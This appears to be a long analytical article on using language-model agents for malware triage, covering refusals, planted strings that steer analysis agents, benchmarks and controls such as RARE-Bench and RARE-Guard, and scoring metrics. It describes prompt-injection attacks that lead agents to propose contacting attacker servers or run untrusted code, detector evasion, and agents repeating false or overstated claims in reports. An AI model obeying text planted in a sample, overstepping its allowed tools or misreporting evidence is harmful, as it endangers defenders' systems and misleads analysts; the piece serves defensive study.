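Zscaler recommends treating a missing verdict as a signal, and says that a scanner should escalate a refused file and never clear it. One could go further and block every refused file as malicious. Whether that is sensible depends on how often the model refuses harmless files:

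share of refused files that are malicious = (a × p) / (a × p + b × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of all files that are malicious, a is the refusal rate for malicious files, and b is the refusal rate for harmless ones. Suppose a pipeline receives 100,000 files, 1% of them malicious, and the model refuses 20% of the malicious files and 2% of the harmless ones. The model would refuse 200 malicious files and 1,980 harmless ones. Only about 9% of the refused files would be malicious, so blocking every refused file would mostly block legitimate software.

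The refusal would still be informative, because it raises the chance of malware from 1% to 9%. That increase justifies checking the file but not classifying it as malware. For 90% of the refused files to be malicious, the model would have to refuse malware about 900 times as often as harmless software. The rates in this example are invented, but nothing in the measurements from Campbell and colleagues or from Guzmán Lorenzo suggests a ratio close to that.

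Refusals would most affect legitimate files that contain sensitive text. Biology software may describe dangerous organisms, a chemistry database may list toxic compounds, and a moderation tool may contain the phrases it is meant to block. Test suites for AI safeguards contain forbidden requests by design. The Hades attackers infected several legitimate bioinformatics packages, and a model might refuse the clean versions as well as the infected ones. No published test appears to measure refusals on files like these. A team could start by running clean releases of such software through its pipeline and comparing the refusal rate with the rates for ordinary programs and malware.

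The planted text can be better evidence of malice than the refusal. A request to an AI model about a forbidden subject has no obvious purpose in a script that downloads a program, but it does in a test suite for AI safeguards. An analyst can tell these cases apart by reading the text in context, but that context is lost when a routing rule receives only the word "refused".

A model that analyses one sample may still refuse a similar one. In one of Guzmán Lorenzo's exploratory runs, Opus 4.6 fully analysed obfuscated malware, although it had refused to help with similar code in readable form.

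## Unsafe actions and false corroboration in analysis agents

A refusal leaves the defender without a verdict, but an agent can do damage even when its verdict is right. It chooses which tools to run, combines their output and may keep notes for later. A string that a simpler pipeline would only misread can therefore change what an agent does and what it saves in its notes.

Suppose InvoiceView.exe contains a planted string that looks like a message from an analysis tool. The agent might treat the string as an instruction and contact a server it names. It might also cite the string as proof of something the program doesn't do, and count it as three pieces of evidence because three tools displayed it. Or it might record the claim as a guess, then treat it as a fact when it reads the record a week later.

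Santos-Grueiro calls each of these a representation-confusion attack. The pipeline extracts text correctly, then treats it as an instruction, as proof or as an established fact without good grounds. In July 2026 Santos-Grueiro published RARE-Bench, a benchmark for such errors, and RARE-Guard, a set of controls against them.

### Programs that behave alike but read differently

RARE-Bench consists of small Linux programs that do harmless jobs, such as reading a configuration file or parsing network messages. Each program comes in several versions. The hostile version contains planted material that promotes a specific unsafe action or false claim, and the clean version omits it. A control version has harmless material added in a similar place, which helps separate the effect of an attack from the effect of extra text.

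An automatic check runs the versions on fixed inputs and compares their output, exit status and side effects with a stored record. The hostile version must match the clean one, so the planted claim is known to be false and a model that accepts it is wrong. The check covers only the chosen inputs, so it doesn't prove that the versions always behave identically. Rebuilding a program with new material also changed at least 2,900 bytes, so each comparison is between two whole builds that differ by more than a single string.

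A model fails only if it follows the planted text, treats it as confirmation or stores it as established. It can quote the text, reject it or list it as an unconfirmed guess without failing. Fixed rules are used to score the replies, and unclear ones are left undecided instead of being counted as safe. One human reader checked 120 replies. The rule-based classification of how the model had used the text matched the reader's in all 65 replies where both were available, but these were only 56% of the replies that the reader found clear.

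None of the programs steals anything or contains live malware. This makes the ground truth reliable, but it also means the benchmark can't measure how often real malware succeeds with these tricks.

### The exploratory study

The first study used 120 versions of 30 programs: 30 clean, 30 control and 60 hostile. It tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, all of which newer models have since replaced. Each model did three reverse-engineering tasks on every version, with four ways of presenting the evidence, and did everything twice:

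120 versions × 4 models × 3 tasks × 4 presentations × 2 runs = 11,520 calls

The effects were small. With no protection, models accepted the planted claim or action in 38 of the 480 hostile runs that had a suitable target, or 8%. The most heavily protected presentation reduced this to 28, or 6%. That presentation combined stricter instructions, labelled evidence, removal of prompt-like text, and a check on the finished reply.

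A closer comparison used 374 pairs of clean and hostile runs in which the scoring rules could decide both runs. Without protection, acceptance was 4.3 percentage points higher for hostile programs than for clean ones, and with protection it was 4.3 points lower. The difference between these two changes is 8.6 points, with a plausible range of 3 to 16. The study changed all four protections together, so it can't show which of them helped, but the check on the finished reply clearly didn't. It removed none of the 28 accepted targets, in 25 cases because it examined a different part of the reply.

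Santos-Grueiro rightly treats this study as exploratory. The list of what counted as a planted target was drawn up after the models had replied, though before those targets were analysed. Only 1,778 of the 5,760 hostile runs (31%) could be compared with a paired clean run.

Without protection, models succeeded at their tasks in 92% of runs on clean programs, 86% on hostile ones and 79% on control versions containing harmless clutter. The clutter seems to have lowered the success rate more than the hostile text did. Without the controls, a tester would probably have blamed the attack for the whole drop from 92% to 86%.

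### Planted requests for an unsafe action

The second study used 20 new programs and two of the same models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Santos-Grueiro fixed the targets, prompts and scoring rules before collecting any replies. Each row of the table covers 40 cases, one for each combination of program and model.

| Source of the request | How the model received the evidence | Model proposed the unsafe action | Runtime allowed it |
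|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean program) | Mixed into the prompt | 0 of 40 | No check in place |
| Hostile program | Mixed into the prompt | 35 of 40 | No check in place |
| Hostile program | Marked as data | 15 of 40 | 0 of 15 |

Marking the sample's content as data and separating it from the analyst's instructions prevented more than half of the unsafe proposals. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but the models still proposed the unsafe action in 15 of 40 cases (38%).

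Another option is to find the planted text before the model reads it. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (Crawford and McClure, 2026) tested ways to detect it in decompiler output. According to Santos-Grueiro, the methods caught all 20 attacks in lists of strings, but only 15 of 24 altered functions in decompiled code. Attacks adapted to the paper's trained classifier evaded it in 13 of 20 cases. An agent with dangerous tools therefore needs a control that still works when the filter misses an attack.

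RARE-Guard places an authorisation check outside the model. The model can't run a tool directly. It has to submit a request containing the name of a tool from a fixed list, arguments in a set format, a purpose and supporting evidence. Ordinary software then checks the request against the list, the format, the analyst's permissions and the resource limits. It rejects requests to open a command line, to run a program or contact an address chosen by the sample's author, or to do anything with unlimited side effects.

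An agent working on InvoiceView.exe could therefore request the decompiled code of any function, but it couldn't contact the server named in the planted string. Even if the model is fooled, its reasoning doesn't affect which actions the software allows.

The check denied all 15 unsafe requests and allowed all 40 matching requests that came from the analyst. Because fixed rules make the decision and always treat the same request the same way, these perfect scores confirm only that the rules covered this action. In a larger system, the rules might still miss some harmful combinations of permitted actions.

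The check also doesn't help if planted text leads the agent to skip every function that uses the network, because the agent then makes no request to deny. The pipeline needs the separate rule that rejects a "benign" verdict until the agent has opened those functions. This rule also helps against fake errors.

Permission does not guarantee a good analysis either. Only 8 of the 40 cases with an authorised analyst request met the study's criterion for task success. Reporting only the authorisation results, which were perfect, would hide these failures.

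### How common are unsafe proposals?

The 35 of 40 figure is not the rate at which hostile programs take control of agents. In a third study, described below, Santos-Grueiro ran the same two model versions in a small working agent on 16 further programs. The planted string reached the model in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action, so the authorisation check had no hostile request to deny.

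The difference between 35 of 40 and 0 of 32 is far too large to be chance, and since the models hadn't changed, the cause must be the programs, the tasks or the way the evidence and tools were presented. The study doesn't separate these causes, so a team can't take either number as an estimate for its own agent. It also can't conclude that a control works from a test in which the attack never reached that control.

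The agent also had only two turns per session and a closed set of tools, whereas a deployed agent may make dozens of calls and use each result to choose the next.

There is evidence that the danger extends beyond small test programs to real products. In "Friendly Fire", a laboratory demonstration published in July 2026, the AI Now Institute induced two programming agents to run untrusted code during a security review. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5), both in modes that approve most commands automatically. Newer models have since replaced all four. The institute told both companies, whose disclosure policies do not cover the finding. Neither had replied to a request for comment when ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you* appeared.

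The AI Now Institute draws a much stricter conclusion than Santos-Grueiro. It advises against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, or whose output informs security decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out most automated malware triage, where every file is untrusted and the verdict determines what happens to it. The institute argues that models can't reliably tell data from instructions, and the 15 unsafe proposals that remained after marking are consistent with that view. But the model doesn't have to make this distinction perfectly if the pipeline gives it no way to carry out an unsafe action.

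The advice is much more convincing for agents with an open command line. A fixed list of tools works because the defender can decide in advance what each tool may do, and nobody can do that for every possible command. But the list also makes the agent less flexible. Malware analysts often write short scripts to decode hidden data, and an agent limited to ready-made tools may get stuck where a script would have solved the problem.

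One compromise is to let the agent run scripts on an isolated machine that has no passwords, network access or customer files. The institute points out that isolation can fail too, and that researchers have found flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. Keeping anything valuable off the machine still limits what an attacker gains from a single bad command.

Human approval is a weaker substitute. If an agent proposes 20 actions per file and examines 500 files a day, someone has to approve 10,000 actions a day. The institute expects people to stop reading such requests carefully, which seems unavoidable at that volume. Approval is more realistic for the few actions that the fixed rules don't allow.

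### One string seen by three tools

False corroboration can occur without any unsafe action. Suppose InvoiceView.exe contains a string that names a file-encryption feature, although the program encrypts nothing. A string extractor lists the string, and the decompiler shows it inside a function. A third tool, which summarises what programs can do, reports "possible file encryption" because it found the string. The agent now has three records that appear to show that InvoiceView.exe is ransomware.

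Suppose also that the pipeline confirms a claim when at least two records support it.

| Claim | Supporting records | Count by tool | Count by origin | Decision by origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypts files | String list, decompiled code and summary, all showing one string | 3 | 1 | Not confirmed |
| Steals passwords | Function that reads the password store; sandbox log of the program opening it | 2 | 2 | Confirmed |

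Counting by tool confirms both claims, so the response team would waste time looking for encrypted files. Only the password theft is confirmed when counting by origin, because the function in the program's code and the sandbox event that happened when the program ran are different pieces of evidence.

The difference matters because agreement is persuasive only when the sources could have disagreed. Suppose a single piece of evidence wrongly supports a claim 10% of the time. If three pieces are independent, they will all be wrong together in

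0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% of cases

If all three repeat one string, the chance stays at 10%. A pipeline that treats them as independent would estimate it at 0.1%, which is 100 times too low.

RARE-Guard applies this idea in two steps. It first checks that each claim has the right kind of evidence. A string proves only that the text is in the file. A claim about what the program can do may need code that the program can reach, and a claim about what it did needs a record of it running. The software then counts the qualifying records, treating those with the same origin as one. It looks up origins in a table that the defender's tools write and the model can't see or change. If too little evidence remains, the claim stays in the report as unconfirmed.

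Santos-Grueiro tested both ways of counting on the same 40 draft reports from GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Counting tool views separately confirmed 23 of 40 false claims. Grouping them by origin confirmed none, and it kept all 40 claims in a separate set of true ones. Santos-Grueiro then gave each record its own made-up origin, and the grouping rule made the same decision as counting views separately in all 384 cases. The improvement therefore came from the information about origins, not from different wording in the drafts.

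The 40 true claims came from 20 programs, each read by two models. If both models tend to succeed or fail on the same programs, a rule that wrongly rejects up to about 14% of such claims could still have rejected none of these by luck. A larger test would be useful, because rejecting true claims is the obvious way for a stricter rule to do harm.

Across eight kinds of test case, grouping raised the share of runs that were both correct and safe from 130 of 320 (41%) to 153 of 320 (48%). The gain of 23 runs equals the number of false claims that grouping blocked. More than half the runs still failed, because grouping fixes only one of the several kinds of error the system makes.

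### Ghidra, r2pipe and angr

In the studies above, Santos-Grueiro supplied prepared evidence. In the third study, the evidence came from real tools: Ghidra, the decompiler used in many of the earlier tests; r2pipe, which lets other software control the radare2 disassembler; and angr, which analyses the paths execution can take through a program. The models were again GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They wrote reports on all 16 programs using the three tools' combined output, and on eight of those programs they also wrote reports using each tool's output alone.

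| Evidence in the report | False claims confirmed, counting by tool | False claims confirmed, counting by origin | True claims confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| r2pipe only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| angr only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| All three | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

Combining the tools confirmed many true claims that r2pipe or angr missed, but without grouping it also confirmed all 32 false ones. Santos-Grueiro designed the hostile programs to produce this kind of repeated evidence, so that rate can't be extrapolated to ordinary malware. The result does show that adding a tool can make a report less reliable if nobody tracks where the evidence came from.

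The zeros for single tools are not strong evidence of safety, because in 47 of the 48 single-tool drafts the model cited no usable evidence for the false claim. The study doesn't show why the models cited more evidence when they saw all three outputs, because repetition, tool names and prominence changed together. Ghidra alone did as well as all three tools with grouping, but this may not justify dropping the other two. The study used eight small programs, and Ghidra handled the Caddy web server badly when Grabowski and colleagues tried it.

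Grouping records by the exact location of a string rejected 16 of the 32 false claims. Those 16 came from eight programs in which the three records pointed to one place in the file. In the other eight programs, the records pointed to different places that the defender's tools had traced to one earlier source. Grouping by location left all 16 false claims from these programs confirmed, and only a rule that followed the records back to their common source rejected them.

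Any such system can group records only by the connections that its tools have recorded. If a pipeline turns the records into prose before checking them, those connections are lost. Two records with no known link may still have an unknown one, so apparently separate origins don't prove independence.

Some false claims are not caused by repetition. With all three tools, the pipeline confirmed a false claim in 6 of 32 reports on clean programs and 4 of 32 on control versions, and grouping changed none of them. These are ordinary errors of the kind that earlier tests measured, and fixing them requires better evidence rules or a better model.

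The rule controlled the list of claims in each report but not the free-text answer. In all 32 hostile cases, the free text repeated the false claim, so what a person would have read did not match the rule's decision. Santos-Grueiro fixed this by having software write the final report from the checked claims only. After that, all 864 reports matched the rule's decisions. A team that adds a claim check to its own pipeline also has to check the final report the analyst reads, since a fluent summary can repeat a rejected claim.

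### When a second tool does help

Combining tools is already common. CrowdStrike, a security company, describes a malware agent that examines a file's code, runs it in a sandbox, looks for similar samples and compares it with more than 5,000 detection rules, then merges the results into one report without human involvement. These results can be very different kinds of evidence, but the number of sources listed in the report doesn't show whether they are independent. Unlike a sandbox event, a rule match on a planted string has the same origin as the string.

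SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* (2026) describes a design in which four agents analyze a malware sample in turn, each with a different reverse-engineering tool. Each agent after the first must verify or reject the previous agent's claims. The company adopted this design after finding that single-tool runs on Apple malware were unreliable. In those runs, the model based claims on decompiler errors and code that never runs, and it invented capabilities.

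Cross-checking between tools should work well against a mistake that only one tool makes. If Ghidra's output for a function is wrong and IDA Pro's is right, the next agent has a reason to reject the claim. But a planted string really is in the file, so all four tools can report it accurately. An agent told to look for working encryption code might reject the ransomware claim, but an agent that only looks for the string would confirm it. Grouping by origin and cross-checking therefore deal with different errors, and a pipeline can use both.

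### Notes that turn into facts

Benkraouda and colleagues describe reverse engineering as forming, testing and revising guesses about a program. An agent's notes will therefore contain many wrong guesses, which are harmless as long as they are labelled as guesses. If an agent saves the wrong guess "may encrypt files, based on one string" and a later summary shortens it to "encrypts files", the next analysis starts from a false claim with no record of the evidence behind it. The error could spread to other samples if the agent uses its notes to recognise malware families.

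RARE-Guard stores each statement with its status, its evidence and a mark showing that the statement came from a sample. Reading the statement back can't change its status. To turn a guess into a confirmed finding, the agent has to submit new evidence and pass the claim check again.

Santos-Grueiro tested this with eight programs and two models, for 16 cases in total. In eight cases, the model's first note submitted the claim as confirmed. The claim check downgraded all eight before storage, so all 16 notes were stored as guesses. In this test, the danger was therefore greater when the agent wrote the note than when it read it.

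The models later read the notes back, once with the status attached and once as plain text. In both conditions, they never asked to treat a guess as confirmed without new evidence. The control on stored notes therefore had no such requests to block, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have blocked them. The software did preserve the status of all 16 notes, but that is a much weaker result.

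When the models received new evidence, 11 of 16 notes with the status attached became confirmed findings, compared with 8 of 16 notes in plain text. The difference could easily be chance, but the comparison is worth repeating on more programs because an agent that can never mark a correct guess as confirmed will repeat the same work every time.

The test covered one save and one retrieval, which is far shorter than the life of notes in an agent with permanent storage, such as Google's. A small distortion that is rare in one step could become likely over many. If each rewrite had a 2% chance of dropping the word "unconfirmed", a note rewritten 30 times would lose it with a probability of

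1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

The 2% is invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real figure for malware notes. The blocking rule is easier to test because an evaluator can send it prepared requests to promote unsupported guesses without waiting for a model to make such a request.

Dividing the work between agents can create a similar problem within one analysis. In the framework Benkraouda and colleagues used, a planning agent directs the agents that run the tools and depends on what they report. Santos-Grueiro cites an experiment outside malware analysis in which Chang and colleagues used planted text to make GPT-4o run code. This worked in 2–4% of attempts when GPT-4o was a single agent and in 72–80% when it was part of a multi-agent system called Magentic-One. Chang and colleagues blamed the handover of tasks, the partial information each agent received and the way the system retrieved text.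 GPT-4o is several generations old, so the rates are probably out of date, but a newer agent that receives only another agent's summary still can't tell whether a claim in it came from a string in the sample.

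## Scoring every outcome of a pipeline

Accuracy figures usually cover only the runs that ended in a verdict, leaving out refusals, aborted sessions and unreadable replies. A malware author can influence how often these occur, so a fair score includes an outcome for every sample the team submitted.

In the invented test below, a team submits 1,000 malicious samples and 1,000 harmless ones.

| Outcome | Malicious samples | Harmless samples | Fail-open pipeline | Fail-closed pipeline |
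|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 850 | 40 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Suspicious | 60 | 60 | Holds for an analyst | Holds for an analyst |
| Benign | 40 | 880 | Releases | Releases |
| Refused | 20 | 10 | Releases | Holds for another check |
| Truncated before a verdict | 20 | 5 | Releases | Holds for another check |
| Malformed output | 10 | 5 | Releases | Holds for another check |

If the team drops the 50 non-answers on malicious samples, then

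recall = 850 / 950 = 89.5%

If it keeps them, then

recall = 850 / 1,000 = 85%

The routing rules determine what happens to those 50 files. Of the malicious samples, a fail-closed pipeline releases only the 40 it labeled benign, so its wrongful-release rate (malicious samples released, divided by malicious samples submitted) is 4%. A fail-open pipeline also releases the other 50, for a rate of 9%. The fail-open pipeline looks slightly better on harmless samples, releasing 900 instead of 880. A team that judged the two settings by complaints about delayed files would choose the fail-open pipeline, even though it releases more than twice as much malware.

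The truncated row contains only runs that stopped before giving a verdict. If the pipeline read a quarter of a file and still returned "benign", the sample belongs in the benign row, with its coverage recorded next to the verdict.

### Counting non-answers as errors

Medical researchers have the same problem with unreadable scans. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends reporting such results separately and counting them as errors, a rule called intention to diagnose. Under this rule, an unreadable scan counts as a false negative if the patient has the disease and a false positive if not.

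Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, applied this rule to GPT-5, which newer models have replaced. They gave it written descriptions of 300 masses in or near the ovary and asked whether each was benign or malignant. One prompt produced 27 inconclusive answers and an accuracy of 73.3%. A second prompt, which added a blood-test result, produced 13 inconclusive answers and an accuracy of 74.7%. Leaving out the inconclusive answers would raise the accuracies to 80.6% and 78.0% and reverse the order of the two prompts, though they are close enough that the difference may be chance.

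Leaving out unusable results does not always distort accuracy estimates. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* re-analysed 26 studies of heart scans with a statistical model that accounted for unreadable scans, and its estimates were close to those obtained by excluding them. This may not hold for malware analysis, because a malware author can deliberately plant text to cause a refusal, and the missing runs may then be the hostile ones. Cloudflare's rates by comment share have this weakness because they exclude malformed responses, while Santos-Grueiro kept provider and parsing failures in the planned totals.

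The share of runs that produce a usable verdict is also worth reporting. *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, a test of dental software, calls this the completeness rate. In the invented test, the rate is 95% for malicious samples and 98% for harmless ones. A gap like this can be an early sign that something in the malware is stopping the analysis.

### Does "suspicious" count as a detection?

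A "suspicious" verdict is a usable result, so it shouldn't go in with the non-answers. Whether it counts as a detection depends on what the score is for. Sava, Küchler and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE-CPG*, scored the same verdicts in two ways. Under the strict reading, only "malicious" counts as a detection. Under the triage reading, malware counts as caught if the model called it malicious or suspicious, and a harmless file counts as correct only if the model called it benign. The average of the two rates is the triage balanced accuracy:

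triage balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of malware not called benign + share of harmless files called benign)

A pipeline that marks every file suspicious scores 0.5, no better than guessing.

In one of their experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite classified 200 Windows programs, half of them malicious, using only metadata. It labeled one of the malicious programs malicious and the other 99 suspicious, and it also labeled 46 of the harmless programs suspicious. Balanced accuracy was 0.505 under the strict reading and 0.770 under the triage reading. Reporting only the second number would hide that the model almost never labeled a program malicious.

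In the main test, eight models received decompiled code from 600 programs, again half of them malicious. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro had similar strict recall, at 65% and 60%. Under the triage reading, DeepSeek caught 97% of the malware and Gemini 77%, but DeepSeek cleared only a third of the harmless programs, compared with 94% for Gemini. DeepSeek marked 41% of all the programs suspicious and Gemini 7%. A team that can check only a few files a day couldn't use DeepSeek this way, despite its high recall. Any report of a triage score should therefore include the size of the suspicious queue and the share of it that is malware.

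The triage formula does not account for non-answers. The invented test would score 0.92 if the pipeline fails closed, treating non-answers like suspicious files, and 0.905 if it fails open, treating them like benign files. This small drop understates the harm, since the wrongful-release rate more than doubles.

### Base rates

The base rate is the share of incoming files that are malicious. Test sets often put it at 50%, but it is usually far lower in practice. Suppose a pipeline with 90% recall and a 4% false-positive rate receives 100,000 files, and 1% of them are malicious:

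true alarms = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

false alarms = 99,000 × 0.04 = 3,960

precision = 900 / (900 + 3,960) = 18.5%

On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, the same pipeline would have a precision of 95.7%.

People who see a low false-positive rate tend to forget how many harmless files it applies to. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Stefan Axelsson warned of this mistake in intrusion detection in 2000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) retells Axelsson's example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false-positive rate. Even if the test catches every case, about 100 healthy people test positive for each sick one. The paper's own detector for malicious commands raised far more false alarms than the team had expected,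 which they later attributed to the same mistake.

They concluded that it is better to have analysts sift through extra false alarms than to risk missing attacks. That is reasonable if there are enough analysts. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues estimate in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) that an analyst needs about an hour to review a security alert. At that rate, two analysts would need about a year to review the 3,960 false alarms.

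To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the false-positive rate in the example would have to fall from 4% to about 0.1%. A test can include this requirement by first fixing the highest acceptable false-positive rate and then measuring recall at that rate. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) treats this measure as the natural goal for antivirus tools, and reports that the earlier studies it identified had either calculated it incorrectly or not explained their method. Choosing the alarm threshold on the same files used for the final score is an easy mistake, and it makes the threshold look better than it will perform on new files.

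A queue of suspicious files is likewise less useful when malware is rare. In the test by Sava and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 37 of the 300 malicious files and 7 of the 300 harmless ones as suspicious, so 84% of its queue was malware. If only 1% of the incoming files were malware, the same rates would produce a queue that was only about 5% malware. Sava and colleagues warn that their queue figures are for comparing models and don't predict the makeup of a deployed queue. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) similarly warns about test sets with too much malware, and recommends discussing false positives in terms of the workload they cause.

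### Measuring the effect of an attack

An attack test compares the verdicts on the same samples before and after a hostile change. Choi and colleagues define two success rates:

strict attack success = samples that changed from malicious to benign / samples called malicious before

soft attack success = samples that changed from malicious to any lower verdict / samples called malicious before

They also number the verdicts (benign 0, unknown 1, suspicious 2, malicious 3) and average how far each sample fell:

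severity shift = sum of (3 − new number) / samples called malicious before

Suppose a pipeline called 20 samples malicious, and after the change it calls 4 of them benign, 1 unknown, 5 suspicious and 10 malicious. Strict success is 4/20, or 20%, soft success is 10/20, or 50%, and the severity shift is (12 + 2 + 5)/20 = 0.95. If 19 of the 20 had instead fallen one step to suspicious, the severity shift would also be 0.95, but strict success would be zero. The average shift doesn't distinguish a few released files from many slightly downgraded ones, so a report should also give the count for each verdict.

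The order of the verdicts is also debatable. Choi and colleagues put "unknown" next to "benign" because an analyst takes no immediate action on an abstention. In a pipeline that holds unknown files for another check, "unknown" is as safe as "suspicious", and the numbering should reflect that.

None of these formulas has a place for a refusal. If planted text made the model refuse all 20 samples, strict success would be zero because no verdict became benign, yet a fail-open pipeline would release all 20. A count of decisions avoids the problem:

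release success = samples released after the change / samples blocked or held before

Every attack success rate also ignores malware the pipeline already missed. If a pipeline detects 10 of 100 malicious samples and still detects those 10 after the attack, its attack success rate is zero, but its recall is only 10%. The score needs to include recall before and after the attack, and a rerun of the unmodified samples to measure how many verdicts change without any attack.

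Confidence loss is the average fall in the confidence score among samples whose verdict stayed the same. It can reveal an effect that doesn't change the verdicts, but it excludes samples whose verdict changed. It can also hide a large fall in a few samples. If one score in ten drops from 0.95 to 0.45 and the rest don't move, the average loss is 0.05, the same as if every score had dropped by 0.05.

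### Coverage, refusals, actions and claims

The measures in the next table catch failures that a verdict score leaves out, but each of them has a gap of its own.

| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Relevant content that the model received and examined / relevant content in the sample | Malicious code that the model read and overlooked |
| Refusal rate on malicious samples | Malicious samples refused / malicious samples submitted | Partial answers that leave out the dangerous part |
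| Refusal rate on harmless samples | Harmless samples refused / harmless samples submitted | Refusals that fall mostly on one kind of software, such as biology tools |
| Unsafe-proposal rate | Runs in which the agent requested an unauthorised action / all runs | Harm from a check that the agent skipped |
| Unsafe-action rate | Runs in which such an action took place / all runs | Attempts that a control happened to stop |
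| Claim precision | Correct claims / claims in the report | Behaviour that the report omits |
| Claim recall | Real behaviours that the report describes correctly / behaviours in the ground truth | Claims that the model invented |

An average can hide the effect of low coverage. In the test by Sava and colleagues, each model read only about 40 functions per program, out of an average of about 1,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro's strict recall was 78% for the smallest fifth of the files and 33% for the largest. Other differences between small and large programs may have contributed, but a team that reported only the overall 65% would not see the gap. Recall by file size is easy to report once the team has recorded the outcomes.

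In the invented test, the refusal rate is 2% for malicious samples and 1% for harmless ones. The ratio of the two shows how much a refusal raises the chance that a file is malware, so a report needs both rates.

An evaluation should count the unsafe actions an agent proposes as well as those it completes. If software denied every unsafe request, the rate of completed unsafe actions would be zero even if planted text had steered the agent in every run. A rate per run also depends on the run's length. If an agent has a 1% chance of making an unsafe request at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 5% chance of making at least one in a run of five steps and a 33% chance in a run of 40. Tests with short runs will therefore underestimate the risk from a deployed agent with long ones.

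Sava and colleagues also checked the reports' claims about the malware against evidence from VirusTotal. Across the eight models (three from the Gemini line, two from the Gemma line, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.6 27B), the reports agreed with that evidence on the malware's capabilities for 75–96% of the samples, on its type for 56–76%, and on its family for only 1–6%. Reports on malware left something out more often (45–56%) than they overstated the evidence (13–22%), while reports on harmless programs overstated it 35% of the time on average. Several of these models now have newer versions.

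Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged this comparison and was also one of the models tested. Its figures measure agreement with VirusTotal's evidence, which can be wrong or incomplete. Still, the gap between capabilities and families is much too large for a small bias in the judge to explain, and it matters to teams that use reports to plan their response. Splitting a report into separate claims and having an analyst check a random sample of them would give a more reliable result.

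### Checking stated confidence against outcomes

A pipeline that blocks or releases files automatically often relies on the model's confidence score. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right:

share of correct verdicts among those with confidence p = p

Of 100 verdicts given with a confidence of 0.9, about 90 should be correct. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) warns that the confidence a model states in words may reflect habits of language more than its actual uncertainty. High stated confidence can also lead people to trust wrong answers.

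To check calibration, a team sorts scored verdicts into groups (bins) of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (verdicts in group / all verdicts) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose 600 verdicts have an average confidence of 0.95 and 84% of them are correct, while another 400 have an average confidence of 0.75 and 72% are correct. The calibration error is then 0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.078.

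A score can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. A model that attaches 0.85 to every verdict and is right 85% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but no threshold can separate its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures that separation as the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This model would get 0.5, the same as guessing. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). It depends on both calibration and separation, so, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a better Brier score can't be credited to calibration alone.

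Security tools have produced scores with this flaw. *RuleForge* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes rules for detecting attacks on websites. When the developers asked the model to rate its confidence in its own rules, the ratings ranged only from 0.7 to 0.9.

Khanna and colleagues had a worse version of the problem at CrowdStrike. They trained Nemotron-3-Nano-30B to reason about security alerts and then label each one malicious or benign. The model's reasoning had already reached an answer before it wrote the label, so it gave the label a probability close to 100% whether the label was right or wrong. They also had an untrained copy of the model judge whether the label was correct, but its scores clustered around 0.731. No alerts scored above any threshold that met the precision target, so the pipeline could not close any automatically.

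Training the second model on labelled outcomes fixed this. The analysts accepted automatic closure if 98% of the closed alerts were benign, and on the validation data the system met that target while closing 80% of the benign alerts. On the following week's data it closed 65% of the benign alerts, and only 90.8% of the alerts it closed were benign, so the malicious share had risen from 2% to about 9%. A simpler model that gave only a label kept its precision at 98.3% on the same data but closed just 22% of the benign alerts. These were alerts rather than files, but a malware pipeline with a fixed threshold can drift in the same way, and a team needs fresh labelled outcomes to notice.

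A change in the base rate can also ruin calibration. In the balanced test set described earlier, 95.7% of the "malicious" verdicts were correct, so a model that gave each of them a confidence of 0.957 would be perfectly calibrated. On the stream with 1% malware, only 18.5% of the model's "malicious" verdicts would be correct.

### Answering fewer files

With a useful confidence score, a pipeline can classify the files it is likely to get right and pass the rest to an analyst. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on weighing the penalty for an error against the penalty for declining to answer. For example, if releasing a malicious file is as bad as 500 analyst checks, a pipeline should release a file without a check only when the chance that it is malicious is below 1 in 500, or 0.2%. To apply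 this threshold, the pipeline needs probabilities that are calibrated for the files it actually receives.

| Minimum confidence | Files answered, of 1,000 | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 40 | 5% |
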